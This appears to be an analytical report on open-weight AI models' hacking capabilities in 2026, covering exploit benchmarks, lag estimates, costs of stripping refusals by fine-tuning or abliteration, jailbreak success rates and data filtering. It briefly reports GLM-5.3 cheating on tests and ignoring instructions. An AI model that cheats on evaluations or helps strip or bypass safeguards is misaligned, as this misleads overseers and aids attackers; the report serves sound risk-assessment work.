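This looks very different from Z.ai's ExploitBench scores, where GLM-5.3 trailed by 24 points. One reason is that Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, while Anthropic compared it with the older Mythos Preview. In July, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, only 3 points above the score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. The two scores come from different set-ups, and Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, a purpose-built programming tool that may have helped it. Still, the partial-credit score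 and the count of complete exploits both put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview.

The other reason is what each measure counts. ExploitBench gives partial credit for early steps, so two models can get almost the same score with completely different results:

| Invented model | Result on the 41 flaws | Partial-credit score | Flaws fully exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Partial control on all 41 | 56% | 0 |
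| B | Full control on 20, and only reaches the flawed code on the other 21 | 55% | 20 |

*Assumes that all 16 flags apply to every flaw.*

On its own, a score of 54.4% could mean anything from no complete exploits to complete exploits for 22 of the 41 flaws. Z.ai also gives a model credit for a step if it managed that step in any of several attempts, whereas Anthropic's figure is the share of individual attempts that produced a complete exploit. A model that fully exploits a flaw in one of three attempts gets full marks for that flaw by Z.ai's method but a 33% success rate by Anthropic's. Because of these differences, GLM-5.3 can earn over half the available points and still fall short of a complete exploit in seven out of eight attempts.

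Partial credit can also hide the most important change. GLM-5.3 scored a little more than twice as high as GLM-5.2, according to Z.ai. But neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had reached full control on any task in the government tests. Open-weight models had therefore gone from no complete exploits to about one in every eight attempts within a few weeks.

Whether to count only complete exploits or give partial credit depends on the attacker's skill. Someone who can't write exploits gets no use from one that is 80% finished, so only complete ones should count for them. An expert may be able to finish it by hand, so partial credit is a fairer guide to how much time the model saves.

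Neither of Anthropic's results is precise enough to rank the two models. Even if all the attempts were independent, a difference of six successes in 410 could easily be due to chance. Repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the comparison even less precise. GLM-5.3 might be as good as Mythos Preview or noticeably worse.

### How much Anthropic's interest matters

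Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains if customers and governments distrust open ones. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, notes this financial motive but thinks Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. Nvidia also has a financial motive, because it sells the chips that people need to run those models.

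Anthropic and Z.ai are competitors, and both describe GLM-5.3 as a strong hacking model. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is, because both benefit from that description. Z.ai wants buyers to think its model is capable, and Anthropic wants them to think it is dangerous.

On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks, according to Fasano and colleagues. CAISI has no product to sell, but it belongs to the US government, which is a rival of China. Critics had accused CAISI of making DeepSeek V4 Pro look weaker than it was, so they would not have expected it to find a Chinese model strong.

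Other testers also found large gains. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.2 had never finished a multi-stage attack scenario. GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

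Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it cheated. This is a reason to be careful with any score from a test that does not guard against cheating. Z.ai took some precautions, such as removing the programs' edit histories from CyberGym and restricting which websites the model could reach. ExploitBench also has protections, so cheating probably does not explain the jump in exploit-building.

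The independent results leave little doubt that GLM-5.3 was far ahead of earlier open-weight models. The evidence that it nearly tied with Mythos Preview relies more on Anthropic's own test. That comparison made GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than it was, because by 29 September Mythos Preview was almost six months old and Anthropic had stronger models. On Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 solved about half as many exploit tasks in six hours as Mythos 5. Anthropic had a good reason to choose Mythos Preview, since it had withheld that model to give defenders time. But the test can show only that one withheld model had lost its lead, not that open-weight models had caught up with the frontier.

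### Epoch AI's six to seven months

On 16 October Epoch AI published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on its cyber index, which combines many hacking tests into one score. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

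This seems to contradict the 4.7-month lag between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Much of the difference may come from the date each lag is counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the result as today's best open-weight model matching the top closed models of "6-7 months ago". Six to seven months before 16 October is mid-March to mid-April, and Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. On that count, Epoch AI and Anthropic put GLM-5.3 at about the same level. If Epoch AI instead counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement, the match would be with models from January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6, and the two would disagree.

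The April jump also makes this estimate fragile, because a model that scores just below Mythos Preview has to be matched with a much weaker one from about two months earlier. Planners can more easily interpret the difference in exploit-building between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models of the same month, which was 24 points on ExploitBench by Z.ai's figures.

### Six releases of Firefox at about $1,000 each

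Benchmarks use old flaws, so Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on something closer to a current attack. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet delivered to users. In this controlled test, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 per release.

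Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, say that the model did this autonomously and that Firefox has over 200 million users. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker copy files from the user's computer.

These exploits gave access to a user's files, so they seem to have gone further than the eight that Mythos Preview built in Anthropic's Firefox test, which usually would not have escaped the browser's sandbox on their own. The two totals are not comparable because Epoch AI counted releases and Anthropic counted repairs. Releases are arguably the better unit for a user, who wants to know whether a usable attack exists against the version on their computer, no matter how many individual repairs the model fails on.

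An exploit of this kind costs $1,000, which a small criminal group can afford, and GLM-5.3's developer cannot shut off copies that people run themselves. A company that had accepted slow browser updates because GLM-5.2 was probably weak at this task needed to change its policy by the autumn.

The attacker still has to get the intended victims to visit the page before they receive Mozilla's update. But the study measured the step that used to require a rare specialist, and criminals have long practised the remaining steps.

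### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert thinks the alarm about GLM-5.3 exaggerates the harm. In his essay "The cyber risk discourse is broken", published on 6 October, he accepted that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos. But more than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that attacks would have accelerated, but without a sudden change in the level of risk. He also thought the prediction that open-weight models would cripple computer systems was testable and about to fail.

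The argument usefully looks at what happened after a release instead of at benchmark scores. It is weaker as a claim about April, because defenders were better prepared when GLM-5.3 arrived. By then the partners in Anthropic's programme had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A quiet September therefore shows, at most, that the world could cope with such a model after defenders had a head start. This objection also has limits, because repairs had lagged far behind discoveries.

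A month is also a short time for evidence of attacks to appear. Attackers need time to adopt a new model, victims may not notice a break-in for months, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer. A lack of known attacks with GLM-5.3 would therefore be expected this early, whether or not the model had made a difference.

Lambert became less confident within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published on 30 October, he describes "Black October", a wave of critical flaws disclosed in widely used software, including GitLab. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. He says he largely stands by the earlier essay but is nervous about it, and that "fine" may be the wrong word when the software industry has to make very costly changes to how it works.

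He still objects to the language some people used in April, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". On Epoch AI's Firefox test, he fairly points out that an attacker needs several things to go right before an exploit does any harm. The wave of disclosures does not settle the dispute, because defenders also find and publish flaws, and a flaw's publication does not show which model found it or whether anyone used it in an attack.

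Lambert may be right that GLM-5.3 caused little damage by October, but an offensive baseline describes capability rather than harm. GLM-5.3 would still be the correct model to represent what a well-equipped attacker could do without being monitored.

### The position in December 2026

The best closed models had advanced before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Mythos 5 was already more than two months old. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after Z.ai's planned release date for the weights. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's general index, 8 points above the October score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

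AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's latest model matches Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, and calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had finished an older range in only one of ten runs in July. The new ranges have stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones, which partly answers the complaint that its simulated networks were too easy.

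AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July, when it estimated four to seven months. The successive matches between open-weight and closed models support this:

| Closed model matched | Available from | Open-weight model | Weights available | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 4.3 months | AISI's short tasks |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 4.7 months | Anthropic's exploit tests |
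| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 4.8 to 5.7 months | AISI's new ranges |

*All dates are in 2026. The lags run from the closed model's first release, restricted or public, to the open-weight model's download date.*

The lag is nearly steady from row to row, and the small increase is not a trend because each row uses a different kind of test. In July nobody knew whether open-weight developers could reproduce a jump as large as April's at their usual speed. Two different companies have since done so. A planner who had used the usual lag to predict when a Mythos-class model would become downloadable would have been right to within a few weeks.

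Open-weight models still trail closed ones by a steady amount of time, but the gap in capability is wide again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished AISI's hardest range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run. If the lag of four to seven months holds again, an open-weight model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability will be downloadable between early January and early April 2027.

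## Removing safeguards from downloaded models, from Llama 2 to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, as Z.ai released it, refuses more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, but these refusals do little to stop an attacker who has the weights. Vonk reports in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of them for about $4,400 and estimated that an experienced team would need only about $1,200. Researchers have removed refusals from smaller models since 2023, and no developer has publicly shown refusals that a determined attacker cannot remove. An analyst can therefore largely ignore an open-weight model's refusals when setting a baseline for attack capability. A closed model is harder to judge because its safeguards do block some attackers, and nobody knows exactly how effective they are.

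### Why the holder of the weights can undo a refusal

Late in training, after a model has learned most of what it knows, its developer usually teaches it to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds to those requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and reverse the change. Their job is also easier than the developer's, because they only need the model to comply, while the developer had to make it refuse many kinds of harmful request and still answer innocent ones that look similar.

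Refusal also seems to depend on a fairly distinct part of a model's internal activity. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single pattern largely controlled whether each one refused. Abliteration, which changes the weights directly, builds on this finding. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusal can involve several such patterns, which may help explain why removing refusal works less cleanly on some models than on others.

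System-level safeguards fail because they are not part of the download. Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Only the training is in the weights. A company that rents out access to GLM-5.3 can add its own filters, but attackers can look for one that doesn't.

Developers also can't fix the safeguards in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. AISI notes that the developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards when someone finds a weakness, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Z.ai could train a more resistant GLM-5.4, but a jailbreak that works on GLM-5.3 will keep working on every existing copy.

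### The Llama 2 studies of 2023

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, after training it extensively to refuse harmful requests. By early November, two studies had shown that others could undo that training for less than $200 per model. Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from the version with 13 billion parameters and reported that it kept its general abilities. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did the same to the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, using one graphics card. Their altered model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two sets of tests and kept its performance on two tests of general ability.

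Llama 2 was poor at hacking with or without its refusals, so removing them gave a criminal little. Removable refusals are a far more serious weakness in a later model that can build exploits.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of a closed model. In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its service while keeping the weights private. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the model on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, was enough to make it comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals somewhat.

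But OpenAI still controlled the altered model, so it could screen customers' training data, test the resulting models and close accounts. Meta could do nothing about a changed copy of Llama 2 on someone else's computer. An analyst judging a closed model should therefore check whether the developer offers fine-tuning and how closely the developer supervises it.

### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it did not

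CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals with 30 requests for help with hacking. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks are also part of legitimate security work. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so those answers were not always useful.

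By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which did not state a malicious purpose. CAISI counted how many of the 300 available turns each model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 was therefore more willing to help with practical exploit development than with questions that openly described a crime, although the practical help is probably more useful to a skilled attacker.

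AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mostly when it had to work out how a finished program functioned. AISI got past these refusals by repeating the tasks a few times. Neither institute had to alter a model's weights to get this help.

CAISI did not test any model with its trained refusals removed. It therefore called its safeguard results a lower bound, since they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. An analyst can learn something from GLM-5.2's refusals about a casual user who types a malicious question into an unaltered copy, but almost nothing about a gang that can pay for an altered one.

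### Three ways past GLM-5.3's refusals

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk gives the results for each of the three approaches, which Anthropic tried 50 times each:

| Approach | GLM-5.3 complied | The same approach with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A false pretext | 64% | Claude refused |
| Control over how the model runs | 92% | Anthropic's service does not allow it |
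| Altered weights | 100% | The weights are private |

With only 50 attempts, the true rate for the first approach could be between about 49% and 77%, but that uncertainty hardly matters to someone who can use the third approach.

Anthropic says that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. This fairly compares what outsiders can do with the two companies' models, but only the false pretext tests how well both resist the same attack. In the other two cases, Claude is protected by Anthropic's control of the model, so the results do not show how well its refusals would hold up if someone stole its weights.

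Anthropic's own removal of the safeguards took about 2,200 GPU hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip. The $4,400 cost implies a price of $2 per hour. Anthropic estimates that a team that had done this before would need about 600 hours, which comes to $1,200 at the same price. Afterwards, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests and did no worse on science questions than before.

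The $1,200 figure is a competitor's estimate, but the conclusion would be the same at $4,400, slightly more than the cost of two of Mythos Preview's Windows exploits. Removing safeguards has also stayed inexpensive as models have grown. GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2, but the estimated cost of removing its safeguards is only about six times the $200 limit of the 2023 studies.

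Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", although Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, because any safeguards Z.ai added turned out to be removable. Anthropic's description is too strong for a casual user, since the model would refuse more than nine in ten of their clearly harmful requests, but it is about right for an attacker willing to spend a few thousand dollars.

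### Altered copies in circulation

Most attackers don't have to spend even that, because they can download a copy that someone else has already modified. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. A copy may perform worse than the person who modified it claims, but an attacker can try several.

Hardware remains a barrier, because GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre equipment to run. But renting that equipment is much easier than getting access to a restricted model.

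Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, measured how altered and unaltered models respond to dangerous requests. For the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were altered versions that third parties had made and put online, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

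Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still gave the requested content. Counting those warnings as refusals would have raised the refusal rate to 72%. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would have provided.

When the testers replaced a request's openly harmful purpose with a research purpose but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

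Whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the pilot. This result is compatible with the case for treating the two kinds differently, because the testers asked each question once and did not try to get around refusals. Falcon3's good result could disappear if someone altered the model, while a Claude user would still have to get past Anthropic's safeguards.

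The pilot is limited evidence about hacking because it covered terrorism and used only text. It also included just two altered models, so the 89% and 100% are examples rather than an average for such models. But they fit Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3, whose altered version refused at most 12% of clearly harmful requests.

### Removing refusals does not add skill

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access only to skills the model already has, so a model that can't write a working exploit still can't write one afterward. Adding new skills takes suitable training material, a way to check the model's answers, and people who know how to train large models. Z.ai had all three when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

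Hostile fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or add to its capabilities, and the costs of the two are easy to confuse. The $1,200 estimate covers only removing refusals. OpenAI tried both on its open-weight model gpt-oss to test what a well-resourced attacker might do with it. An analyst who hears that someone has "fine-tuned" a model for attacks needs to know which they did before raising the baseline.

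Removing safeguards adds little for tasks that a model already attempts, as GLM-5.2 does with exploit-building. It matters more when the request itself reveals the crime, such as a request for help sabotaging a named company. Without safeguards, the attacker also doesn't have to disguise each request, and a refusal is less likely to stop an automated attack halfway.

Removal may also damage the model, though the evidence so far suggests that the loss is small on ordinary tests. That evidence includes the results for Llama 2 and GLM-5.3. Arditi and colleagues also found that most of their altered models scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but worse on a test of truthfulness. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (July 2026), Fafuła reported side effects on how altered models from several families make decisions. Larger models can also be altered, since Hadetskyi,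 Pasquini and Sorokin reported experiments in the same month on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

Science questions are a weak test of whether an altered model can still carry out an attack. Each answer is short, and one mistake does not affect the next question. In a long attack, small losses compound. Suppose removing the safeguards made a model 1% less likely to get each step right. Its chance of completing all 32 steps of AISI's "The Last Ones" would fall by more than a quarter, because 0.99^32 is about 0.72. A 1% loss could easily go unnoticed on a short test.

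ExploitBench would be a good way to measure how much skill GLM-5.2 loses when its safeguards are removed. The original model does not refuse the benchmark's tasks, so any drop in the altered version's score would reflect lost skill. On a test that the original often refuses, the altered version could score higher by attempting more tasks, even if it were worse at each one. Until someone publishes a comparison of the two versions on ExploitBench, the original's score is a reasonable baseline for the altered version's skill at building exploits, perhaps with a small deduction for long attacks.

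### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Tamirisa and colleagues described one of the best-known methods in 2024. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusted the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. Ordinary refusal training often fails much sooner.

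In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and another, and found that small changes to the test set-up could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. They warned that such evaluations can easily make a defence seem stronger than it is. In May 2026, Kuo, Yadav and Smith reached a similar conclusion about defences against fine-tuning, describing them in their paper's title as "susceptible to simple attacks".

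The developer is at a disadvantage because it cannot change the defence after release, while attackers can study the published weights for years and only one of them has to succeed. A defence that raised the cost of removing the safeguards from $1,200 to $120,000 would still stop most individuals from doing it themselves. But a state or a rich gang could pay, and if either published the altered copy, the defence would no longer protect against anyone.

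This approach is also hard to apply to hacking. A developer might be willing to make a model permanently bad at answering certain questions about dangerous pathogens, or leave such material out of its training data. But defenders routinely find and reproduce software flaws, and a model without that skill would be much less useful to them. So a tamper-resistant model would probably have to keep the skill and judge each user's purpose, which an attacker can lie about.

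AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination. Its work on open problems covers how developers train, safeguard, audit and provide access to open-weight models. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing the refusals from their own models before release and to publish the results. Analysts could then see what removal costs and how much skill the altered model kept. The test could also persuade a developer to delay a dangerous release, though it would not make the model safe.

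### How much to subtract from each score

An open-weight model's refusal rate should count for very little in the baseline. The analyst can start with the model's capability score and lower it only if there is evidence that removing the safeguards reduces capability. If the original model refused part of the test, its score is too low, and the analyst should use the score of a version without safeguards instead.

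CAISI measured closed models with their system-level safeguards off, so those scores need a larger and much less certain deduction for most attackers. Closed models retain some value to attackers even with the safeguards on, because attackers can disguise requests or find jailbreaks. The companies are still looking for weak points themselves, and Anthropic has invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

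Refusal rates are a poor substitute for the deduction. GPT-6 Astra, for example, declined 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But attempts are not independent, OpenAI has other safeguards, and an attack may require dozens of successful requests in a row. The 91.5% figure could greatly overstate or understate the protection, depending on which of these effects is stronger.

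An analyst can instead work out how strong the safeguards would have to be for the open-weight model to become the better choice. Suppose a closed model scores C, an open-weight model scores O, and removing its refusals leaves the open-weight model with a share r of its skill. The open-weight model is more useful to an attacker if the closed model's safeguards take away more than this share of its score:

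1 − (r × O / C)

Vonk gives two of CAISI's September results for GLM-5.3 and the best American score on the same test, measured with safeguards switched off:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Best US score | Share safeguards must remove if GLM-5.3 keeps all its skill | If it keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% | 39% | 45% |
| ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% | 79% | 81% |

*The last two columns are calculated from CAISI's scores.*

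Whether an attacker would do better with GLM-5.3 or the closed model depends heavily on the test and barely on the damage from refusal removal. If safeguards took away 60% of the closed model's score, GLM-5.3 would lead on ExploitBench by 61 points to 40, but the closed model would still lead on ExploitGym by about 18 points to 9. A criminal with ordinary access might therefore prefer the downloaded model for easier exploits and keep trying to get past a closed model's safeguards for the hardest ones.

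No published result shows whether 60% is close to the truth. Fable 5's safeguards stopped all progress on hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests, but those tests did not include attempts to bypass the safeguards. CAISI measured how far models with ordinary safeguards got before the models stopped helping, which is closer to what an analyst needs. The most useful new measurement would be the score a skilled attacker reaches on the same hacking test in a fixed time, using an ordinary account with every safeguard on.

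## Testing gpt-oss for biological risk after hostile fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as useful as possible to someone planning a biological or cyber attack. On most tests the altered copy still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of the open-weight models already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Newer models have made the scores obsolete, but finding out what an attacker could turn an open-weight model into and comparing that with what attackers already have is still a sound way to set a baseline.

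### OpenAI in the role of the attacker

Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that refusal rates describe only the model as released, which a determined attacker will change. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. Such an attacker would be a state or a very rich gang, with far more money than someone who spends $1,200 on removing refusals.

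The researchers worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters. They first reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0% without harming its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking. For both, they used the methods OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. OpenAI did not publish the altered versions.

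OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves but cover skills an attacker would also need.

| Test | What it covers | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
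| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

*The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.*

Part of the improvement came from removing refusals. The released version scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned version scored below the 54% that a strong expert achieves, although the researchers had trained it specifically to find the kind of protocol errors used in that test.

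TroubleshootingBench deserves more weight than the other three tests because a model cannot have memorised its answers. Scientists based the questions on procedures they had used themselves, which are not online. On this test, even the unaltered gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open-weight models. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little in biology therefore holds for most of the tests, but TroubleshootingBench supports it least.

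SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

### Why hacking practice added so little

The cyber training used 264 capture-the-flag puzzles. On a separate set of professional-level puzzles, the altered model's score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on five small cyber ranges unless the testers gave hints. The researchers also tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's performance, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code in private could fail that many times unnoticed, but so many failures on a live network would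 probably expose an intruder.

Removing refusals could not help gpt-oss on the cyber tests, because it had never refused them. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with hacking.

These findings soon became outdated. Eleven months later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack in one of ten runs. Z.ai then more than doubled GLM-5.2's score for building exploits with about two months of extra training, whereas OpenAI's extra training had barely improved gpt-oss. The results probably differ because hacking practice helps a model much more if it can already work through a long task, as OpenAI's account of the failures suggests. The 2025 study therefore doesn't establish that hostile fine-tuning adds little skill to current models.

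### One question about danger, another about difference

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) distinguishes two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second is whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

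The comparison with o3 helps assess whether gpt-oss is dangerous, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in biology. It does not show how far gpt-oss trailed the closed frontier, because o3 was no longer the closed model that worried OpenAI most. The company had released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and was treating it as High in biology.

The comparison with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 bears on marginal risk, the risk that releasing the model adds, which can differ from how dangerous the model is in itself. Releasing a very dangerous model adds almost no risk if people can already download its equal, and a model can be well ahead of every other open-weight model and still be harmless.

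OpenAI did not retrain the open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. That makes its finding that gpt-oss adds little risk more convincing. But an attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, so the finding that it stayed below High is less secure. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group accepted that finding after reviewing the tests.

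Wallace and colleagues also warn about relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open-weight model is only slightly better than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking significant.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model Beam with 12 other open-weight models, and no closed ones, on biology tests. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk "Limited", which means that Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. On a test about human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%, just ahead of GLM-5.2 with 60.7%. That difference is meaningless, but the next developer can now use Beam as the comparison. All 13 models scored far above the expert reference score of 31%. Because the rating is relative to other open-weight models, every new model could be rated "Limited"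 while open-weight models as a group became steadily more dangerous.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

If a model never learns dangerous biology, an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering some hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. The reduction had no visible effect. Judging by a comparison with the closed model o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the reduction, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

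O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and others on data without the documents their filters linked to dangerous biology. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

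The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker would. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training could resist. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing material, whereas refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model.

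However, an attacker can supply the missing information. The filtered models could use it when the researchers put it in the prompt, and a search tool would have the same effect. A second defence, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material and gave some protection against this. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. This is a serious weakness for current models, which routinely search the web. Browsing and the removal of refusals were the two main sources of the altered gpt-oss's improvement in biology.

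The resistance is also less impressive in money than in steps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19

One high-end AI chip running at 40% of its rated speed could do that in about nine hours, which costs less than $20 at $2 an hour. The experiment therefore shows little about an attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed. Such an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text and an expert to check what the model had learned from it. The models were also weak to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version correctly answered half of a set of four-option questions, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

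An October 2026 study gave a less encouraging result for protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chat models learn patterns in text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, and the effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, for about $80 even with the largest model.

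One study found filtering durable and the other did not, but the attacks they tested were fairly close in cost. The filtered chat models resisted an attack that cost perhaps $20, while an $80 attack undid the filtering in the protein models. The models are too different for either figure to predict the cost of undoing filtering in a chat model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Still, the later result is a reason for caution, because AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

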